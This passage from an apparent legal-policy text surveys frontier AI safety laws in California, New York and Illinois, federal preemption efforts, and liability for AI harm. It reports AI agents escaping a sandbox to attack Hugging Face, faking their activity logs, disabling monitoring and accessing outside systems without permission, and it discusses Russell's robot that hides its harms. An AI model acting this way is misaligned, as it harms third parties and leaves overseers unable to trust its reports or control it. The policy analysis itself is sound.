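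Frontier developers must publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

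A model used only inside the company does not need such a report, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if they explain the redactions and keep the original for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the full safety protocol on request. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General may need a subpoena.

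### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
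2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Members of the public can report incidents too, which is close to what Russell proposed on page 252. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without company names.

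SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must set up an internal channel for anonymous warnings and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

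These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a sales product who notices that a model has switched off its monitoring would probably not qualify. She could still use California's general whistleblower law if she reported a legal violation, but some serious dangers are not illegal.

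Only the Attorney General can sue over the safety duties, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so one that skipped its basic report would break the law without risking this fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The version it passed was much closer to SB 1047. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before releasing a model, give it to the authorities, review it every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sought $10 million for a first violation and $30 million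 for later ones. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Assembly Member Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept some of his own provisions. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes an earlier stalemate in which Hochul treated her rewrite as a final offer and legislators rejected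 it.

Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law starts on 1 January 2027. It has the same basic parts as SB 53, including a published framework, but differs in several ways:

- Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, where California allows 15 days.
- A new office receives the reports. It belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in New York.
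- Large developers must register with the office and disclose who owns them. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) describes the registration and reporting duties as additions to the original act.
- The department can write rules as well as enforce the law.
- The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The power to write rules could become the most important of these differences. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives and reviews documents. New York's department might be able to specify what a useful framework must contain, if the courts interpret its powers that broadly. It has experience supervising companies that would rather not disclose their risks, but much less experience testing AI models.

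The shorter deadline may matter less than it seems, because the amendments largely adopted California's definitions. An event that isn't a critical safety incident under California's law often won't be one under New York's either.

### What survived the veto

The table compares SB 1047 as California's legislature passed it with the two laws in their current form.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
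|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Largely as in SB 53 |
| Written safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes |
| Publication of the plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Risk assessment before release | Yes, with records that let others repeat the tests | A published summary of any assessment under the company's own framework | Largely as in SB 53 |
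| No release at an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No; the amendments removed it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | None |
| Disclosure of ownership | No | No | Yes |
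| Highest fine | 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The laws that passed kept SB 1047's duties to write plans and report incidents in some form. They dropped its audits and the duties that could have stopped a release or a running model. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act had also included audits and whistleblower protection, MultiState notes. A company that spent $100 million on computing power for a model would have risked a $10 million fine for a first violation of SB 1047, ten times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 1047's fines would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's apply to a missing document.

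### Illinois brings back the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance each year, which no other state does. In most other respects, the Act follows the Californian and New York laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) adds that the Act strengthens internal whistleblower channels and stops Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI themselves.

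The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will check whether a company complied with the act, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following that framework.

An Illinois audit may still help people elsewhere. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. The same few developers sell the same models in all three states and are unlikely to leave Illinois to avoid an auditor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

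### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework. It is less clear whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

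*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken both its own framework and the rule on reports at release. The allegation remains unproven, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had made a written promise that outsiders could check.

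The incident rules did worse. The officials who administer SB 53 believe it didn't require OpenAI to tell the state when its models attacked Hugging Face in July. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site reports that SB 53 also didn't cover several other incidents, in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems and OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

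Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so the first three kinds of incident don't fit. The fourth, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception for evaluations as covering OpenAI's test. But the exception applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

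Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a report on the incident. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. It also reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deceiving the developer, but a lawyer for the state would still have to show that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

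OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This may come even closer to the fourth kind of incident. Outsiders can't find out whether the company filed a report with the state, because such reports are confidential.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has pursued OpenAI mainly under older laws. He opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena in late September. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

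Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

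The Attorney General's choice of older laws makes sense, because under SB 53's penalty clause he can seek only a fine. Published safety claims may still help him, since part of his case is that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests, and he needs public statements to prove that.

### How much a published report can establish

SB 53 permits redactions that are necessary to protect security or trade secrets, and it accepts a summary in place of a full report. A developer might report that its newest model poses little risk because its monitoring would catch any misbehaviour, but black out several cases in which the monitoring failed. A careful reader could still form too favourable a view, even if every visible sentence was true. The ban on misleading statements might cover an extreme case, but someone would first have to find out what was missing.

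Outside investigators can see more, but only as much as the company allows. OpenAI chose to give METR and Redwood Research access after the Hugging Face attack, and set the terms. Mission Local reports that they could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

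Within those limits, the investigators established a good deal about what the agents did, including the faked logs, but much less about the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it hardly dealt with OpenAI's failures as an organisation. He thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when.

SB 53 does little to resolve such questions. Large developers have to describe how they use outside assessors and how involved those assessors were with each new model, but the law does not give assessors a right to see anything.

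### The federal attempt to displace state laws

Even these limited laws have powerful opponents in Washington. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withholds part of a federal broadband programme's money from states whose AI laws count as "onerous".

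An executive order can't repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but the president must rely on a statute or other legal authority. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, made this point within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force can still ask a court to rule that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution, and a state that depends on broadband money may not want to risk losing it.

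Such pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered automated decisions, not frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. The legislature then replaced it with a weaker law based on notices, which the governor signed in May 2026. No court had ruled by then, so the legal question stayed open.

In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argues that federal law already displaces parts of acts like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this. A policy statement doesn't bind the courts, so the argument can weaken SB 53 or the RAISE Act only if a judge accepts it.

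In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on the development of AI for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced models.

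The two representatives' FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would not affect other state rules, including those that protect minors or apply to people who use AI.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan under which federal law would set only a minimum. States could keep stricter rules, but federal law would override weaker ones. This minimum could be hard to apply. If Congress required a report within ten days and counted every escape from a test environment as an incident, New York's deadline would be stricter but its definition of an incident would be narrower. Someone would then have to decide which law protected people more.

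Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so Congress is less likely to pass a weak federal law that displaces strong state ones. As of 5 December 2026, it had passed no such law. SB 53 was in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January. SB 53 includes a clause stating that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of transparency laws start from the premise that legislators know little about AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that early rules may lock in the wrong measures because AI changes so quickly, but that waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies know the most about their models, so they design the safety measures and disclose their reasons, and the state checks their claims.

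*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A framework is easier to revise than a statute, and a statute written in 2024 might have specified tests that 2026 models would pass while doing things nobody had thought to test for.

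Under SB 53, a company can also be fined for ignoring its published framework, whereas the voluntary commitments of July 2023 carried no such penalty. The law therefore turns promises that AI companies were already making into legal duties, with little added burden for a careful company. Newsom was also willing to sign it. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, though he doesn't regard the work as finished.

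Critics answer that a company that writes its own rules can write easy ones. SB 53 may encourage this, because a detailed promise is easier to break than a vague one. KQED cites the latest AI Safety Index from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points. SB 53 allows a company to make such changes if it publishes them with a justification, which no official has to accept.

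Competition can discourage companies from lowering their standards, because a company that does so visibly may lose customers and employees. Journalists can also compare its old framework with the new one. But this pressure works only for failures that outsiders can see, and the most serious failures of 2026 happened inside the companies. It is also weak if every large developer lowers its standards at the same time.

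Ziosi and co-authors concede part of this. They want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure the state hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor to their report has moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These ties make the report's call for more outside checking somewhat more persuasive, because Anthropic and OpenAI would face the checks. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has also called for a stronger SB 53.

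The laws' first year supports starting with transparency much more than it supports stopping there. It takes little technical knowledge to see that a state should be told when a developer's own models attack another company, even if no one is hurt. An auditor who can see unredacted evidence could find what a published report leaves out, and Illinois has shown that a legislature can require an auditor without prescribing how to build a model. Deciding what standard the auditor should apply is harder. Until a legislature or regulator sets one, outsiders can check whether a developer kept its commitments but not whether those commitments were adequate.

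### The grades

| Idea | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who monitor AI's progress | Enacted | Enacted in part |
| Planning for catastrophic risk, and strict control of self-improving AI | Enacted in part | Enacted in part |
| Third-party oversight of software | Enacted in part | Enacted in part |

The first idea is the "insight" Musk asked for in *Life 3.0*. The EU's AI Office fits it well because its staff can demand documents and evaluate models themselves. California's agencies receive reports and must review the law's definitions, but SB 53 gives them no power to test models. New York's office has not opened yet.

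The second idea combines two of the Asilomar Principles. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Neither law imposes the strict controls on self-improving systems called for in principle 22. A developer in California has to describe how it manages the risks of using its models internally, but it could comply and still let a model design its own successor.

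Third-party oversight comes from Russell's complaint on page 252 of *Human Compatible* and is not one of the sixteen ideas. The state laws cover only a few developers, and the only mandatory audit starts in 2028. The AI Office has stronger powers over those same companies but no duty to inspect a model before release. Under these laws, most of the software Russell complained about still reaches users without any outside check.

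## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a person injured by an AI model claim compensation. The injured person must rely on general liability law, which usually requires proof that somebody was careless. Strict liability does not require that proof. In most American states, for example, dog owners must pay for a bite even if they had no reason to expect one. *Life 3.0* relays a hopeful proposal for applying strict liability to machines, while *Human Compatible* gives a reason to think strict liability would fail.

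### A car that holds its own insurance

Tegmark imagines that self-driving cars halve the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, and that carmakers get 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. He asks whether the occupants, the owner or the manufacturer should pay after a crash. The legal scholar David Vladeck suggests that the car itself should pay, through insurance that the law would allow and require it to hold. Safe models would qualify for very low premiums, while high premiums would make models from careless manufacturers too expensive to own.

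Vladeck wanted strict liability for a small group of hard cases, in which a car works as built but still does something it was programmed not to do. If a sensor fails, the victim can already sue the manufacturer, and courts can infer a defect even when engineers can't find it. Toyota, for example, agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion with owners of cars said to accelerate by themselves, although nobody had isolated the cause. Under strict liability, Vladeck thought it might be unfair to charge the manufacturer alone when suppliers had made the sensors and written the code. The companies and the buyer could instead pay jointly for an insurance policy in the car's name, and the car would stop running if the policy lapsed.

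After discussing insured cars, Tegmark considers computers that own property. They could trade shares and hire people, and machines could end up owning most of the economy. He notes that corporations, which aren't human either, already own most of it.

However, the first step doesn't have to lead to the others, because a legislature can give a machine one legal capacity and withhold the rest. Maritime law has long let people sue a ship, and a court can seize and sell the ship to pay them, but ships have not gained the right to own shares as a result.

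### What a premium rewards

An insurer that knows a car's record charges roughly the expected cost of its accidents plus a margin. If *p* is the chance of an accident in a year, *L* the average claim and *m* the margin, the premium is *p* × *L* × (1 + *m*). The figures below are invented and use an average claim of $40,000 and a margin of 25 percent.

| | Safe machine | Unsafe machine | Unsafe machine that hides nine tenths of its harm |
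|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in a year | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected claims | $200 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Premium | $250 | $2,500 | $250 |

If making the unsafe machine safe costs $1,000 a year and cuts the premium by $2,250, the improvement pays for itself. Vladeck makes this argument, and it is sound. Some evidence also suggests that insurers could tell safe machines from unsafe ones. In 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. They found 92 percent fewer injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims for the driverless cars.

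But the calculation works equally well if the owner or manufacturer holds the policy. Making the car itself liable mainly limits what the victim can collect. If nobody else is liable, the victim can collect only the value of the policy and perhaps the value of the wrecked car, even if the manufacturer has billions of dollars.

The last column shows a more serious problem, which is that a machine can lower its premium by hiding harm as well as by doing less of it. The premium is *p* × *d* × *L* × (1 + *m*), where *d* is the share of harm that someone traces to the machine. When *d* is one tenth, the unsafe machine costs no more to insure than the safe one. Spending $1,000 on safety no longer saves money once people trace less than half of the harm. If hiding the harm costs only $100, the insurance market creates a financial incentive to hide it.

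Courts could in principle correct for this by multiplying damages. If victims trace one harm in ten, courts could award ten times the loss for each traced harm, and the premium would return to $2,500. But courts would have to know what share of the harm goes untraced, and multiplying damages doesn't help if victims trace none of it.

Cars suit Vladeck's argument because a crash is hard to hide, though a company can still hide part of what happened. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

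### Robbie and other people's money

Russell is concerned with a machine that itself hides the harm it causes. On pages 215–216 of *Human Compatible*, Harriet's robot, Robbie, is loyal only to her. She has a meeting with a secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary, so Robbie causes a computer malfunction that delays his plane. If Harriet doesn't care about other people, Robbie may also take money from their bank accounts for her.

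Some people have proposed strict liability, under which Harriet or the manufacturer would pay for anything Robbie did. Robbie would then have a reason to keep Harriet out of trouble. Russell replies that this "simply ensures that Robbie will act undetectably". In the calculation, Robbie can protect Harriet by lowering *p* or *d*, and lowering *d* lets her keep the money.

The argument assumes that the machine cares only about its owner, that the owner is indifferent to everyone else, and that the machine can easily hide its actions. A dog meets none of these conditions well, so the comparison with dog bites fails. The third condition seemed unlikely in 2019, but agents in the attack on Hugging Face have since faked parts of their activity logs.

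Russell's conclusion that strict liability "doesn't work" is still too strong. His objection applies to any law that depends on catching the wrongdoer, including the law against theft. Negligence law would do worse, because victims would have to uncover carelessness as well as the harm. Strict liability would at least compensate victims who discovered the harm.

It also matters whether the owner or the manufacturer pays, and Russell makes his argument only about the owner, Harriet. Suppose a company has sold a million Robbies, each of which steals once a year and has one chance in a thousand of being caught. Harriet will probably never hear about a theft, but the manufacturer will face about a thousand discovered thefts in the first year, more than enough to reveal a pattern. Because discovery is almost certain for the company, making manufacturers liable gives them a strong reason not to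 build such a robot. This reply to Russell fails only if the machines are almost perfect at hiding their thefts, or if the company can hide the pattern too.

Russell also objects that a loyal robot could treat other people badly without anyone being liable. It would cut in line at the supermarket and walk past a man having a heart attack so that its owner's ice cream didn't melt. Most of this is legal, and he expects that legislatures would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to keep up. He therefore wants machines to take other people's preferences into account. But he admits that nobody would buy a completely impartial robot, which might leave its hungry owner to help people in Somalia. Robots would have to keep some loyalty to their owners, and somebody would still have to pay for the harm when a robot got the balance wrong.

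### Electronic persons

On page 126 of *Human Compatible*, Russell attacks a proposal from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. He points out that the robot would be liable instead of its owner or manufacturer, and would need its own assets. He also asks, "If we were to imprison the robot for nonpayment, why would it care?"

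A robot with enough money could compensate its victims whether it cared or not. A corporation can't go to prison or feel regret either, but its managers and shareholders care about losing money. Someone would also have to care about the robot losing money.

Russell's account of the off switch also suggests that a robot might care about imprisonment after all. A machine with a fixed objective would have the same reason to avoid a cell as to avoid being switched off, so it would also have a reason to hide what it had done. Punishment therefore either has no effect on the robot or gives it the incentive that Russell describes on page 216, and his conclusion still holds.

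The full Parliament adopted the proposal on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123. It asked the Commission to consider electronic personality as a long-term option, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected in an open letter the following year, partly because the new status could relieve manufacturers of responsibility. The Commission never put the idea into a draft law. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

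Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. The three laws also deny it to animals or parts of nature, such as lakes. An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from marrying or owning property.

These bans stop a company from shifting liability to a robot that has no money, but they don't determine who pays instead. They also may not prevent machines from controlling property. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that people could set up a limited liability company whose operating agreement obliges it to follow a program's decisions. The program would then control the company's property without being a legal person itself.

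### The liability directive the EU withdrew

In 2020, the European Parliament dropped the idea of treating AI systems as "electronic persons" and asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, according to its paper *AI liability directive*. Parliament's draft would have capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million and required operators to carry insurance.

The Commission proposed a weaker law, the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022. A victim would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault caused the damage unless the defendant proved otherwise. This presumption would have helped victims who could show that a company broke a rule but not how the breach affected a complicated model's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

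Negotiations on the proposed AI Liability Directive stopped until the AI Act was finished. In September 2024 the Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and replacing it with a regulation on all software, with a mix of strict and fault-based liability. Five months later the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

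The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament was divided over the directive. In May 2025, its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, while its legal affairs committee still planned to vote on it. Some members and governments resisted the withdrawal, according to Euronews, but the Commission confirmed it that summer. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the official notice appeared on 6 October 2025.

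### Software becomes a product

The EU did finish the other half of its reform, the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

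Under the new directive, software is a product even if the company gives it away, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* explains. The directive excludes only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

A manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, but only if its product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale, so the manufacturer may be liable for harm caused by what the product learns later. The manufacturer also remains liable for faulty updates under its control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

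The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For AI this would often be impossible without help, so the directive provides some:

- If the victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
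- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, including while the company still controlled the product.

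These rules would resolve most of Vladeck's hard cases without making the car a legal person. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian for no reason anyone can find, her lawyer can argue that the crash was an obvious malfunction, or that a defect is likely but too difficult to prove. Vladeck would also have denied the company the defence that the defect was undiscoverable. That defence may become important for large AI models, because their developers often can't explain a particular output.

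The presumption about safety rules will be weaker at first than the drafters intended, because many of the rules that an AI system could break are the AI Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems. Until those requirements apply, victims will have to rely on other safety laws or one of the other routes.

The directive also limits what it covers to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

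| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A faulty update makes a robot mower injure a child | Yes |
| A companion app causes clinical depression | Yes, if the app was defective |
| Robbie takes money from a stranger's account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An AI agent wrecks a company's servers | No, because only individuals can claim |
| The hiring program from Lyon wrongly rejects an applicant | No, unless the rejection causes one of the listed kinds of damage |

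When the directive does not cover a case, the victim needs another legal basis, usually national fault-based law. The withdrawn directive would have helped in these cases. They include Russell's examples, since passengers on a delayed plane have normally lost only time and money.

The directive doesn't solve the problem of hidden harm either. A person who doesn't know that a machine caused her loss can't present a plausible claim, so she can't use the disclosure rule. She has three years to sue from when she should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, even if she never found out.

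Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't use the directive directly against a private company.

### "The AI did it"

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount after the trip. The airline refused to give him the discount and argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

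The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) uses the case to explain why California needed a law to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, although it had found no defendant who had succeeded with that argument. AB 316 applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system. It passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

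The state's Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet feared that the bill would bar any evidence about what an AI system had done. Amendments in September 2025 addressed this, and under the final text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants may still present evidence about causation and about whether the harm was foreseeable.

Suppose Robbie empties a neighbour's account and the neighbour sues Harriet in California. Harriet can't argue that Robbie acted on its own, but that exception lets her argue that she took reasonable care and had no way of knowing that a household robot would rob a bank account. If the claim is for negligence, she may win. CITED, a group that supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill didn't make the plaintiff's case easier to prove.

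AB 316 is therefore much closer to a personhood ban than to strict liability. It prevents responsibility from passing to the machine, but it doesn't ensure that any person or company is held responsible. It will matter more if AI systems become more independent and the excuse that the AI acted on its own becomes more believable.

### Who is driving

States have had to be more specific about cars, because traffic law imposes duties on a driver. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences. In California, police had no ordinary way to ticket a car with nobody in it. Since July 2026, they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.

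Tennessee's 2017 law comes closest to Vladeck's proposal. When courts determine the liability of a car's owner, they treat the automated system as the driver if it was fully engaged and the owner used it properly. The rule protects the owner, but the system has no money and isn't the policyholder, so a victim will normally claim on the insurance or sue the manufacturer. Michigan explicitly requires carmakers that run certain fleets to insure the cars and assume liability whenever the automated system is at fault.

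Some US states also require more insurance for automated cars than for ordinary drivers. Tennessee requires $5 million of cover for a driverless car, and California requires companies that test or deploy automated cars to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance. The EU already requires insurance for every motor vehicle, including automated ones.

Courts still need a standard for judging how self-driving cars drive. Axios' *A brave new world* describes the lawyer Nathan Greenblatt's suggestion that they treat the software like a human driver and ask whether it drove negligently. This would avoid costly arguments about design. But a car that sees in every direction and never gets tired should probably be held to a higher standard than a reasonable human. Otherwise, its manufacturer would have little reason to improve it once it drove as well as a reasonable human.

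Liability is harder to assign when a person and a car share the driving. In August 2025, a Miami jury found a driver two thirds responsible and Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash that happened while the driver was looking for a dropped phone with Autopilot on. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Vladeck's proposal doesn't cover such a crash because it assumes that no human contributed.

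### Bills to widen liability or limit it

A Rhode Island bill of 2025, S 358, came closest to the strict liability that Russell discusses. Developers would have had to compensate people other than the user if a model did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, even if the developer had been careful. The neighbour whose bank account Robbie emptied could therefore have claimed against Robbie's manufacturer, but not for thefts he never discovered. The bill didn't pass that year. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed treating AI systems as products under federal law, so that injured people could sue over a dangerous design.

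Other bills would protect developers. California's SB 813 would have let private organisations designated by the Attorney General certify AI models. A certified developer would have had a presumption in its favour if sued. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2025. OpenAI supported SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

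A liability shield could encourage companies to meet a standard, and it spares careful ones the cost of unpredictable lawsuits. But the exchange is fair only if the standard is good. Under SB 3444, a company could have earned protection against claims for mass deaths by publishing documents it had written itself. Outside certification is better in principle, but the certifiers would compete for customers who want a certificate. Vladeck argued that strict liability could also make costs predictable, and it doesn't leave the victim to bear them.

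### The chatbot lawsuits

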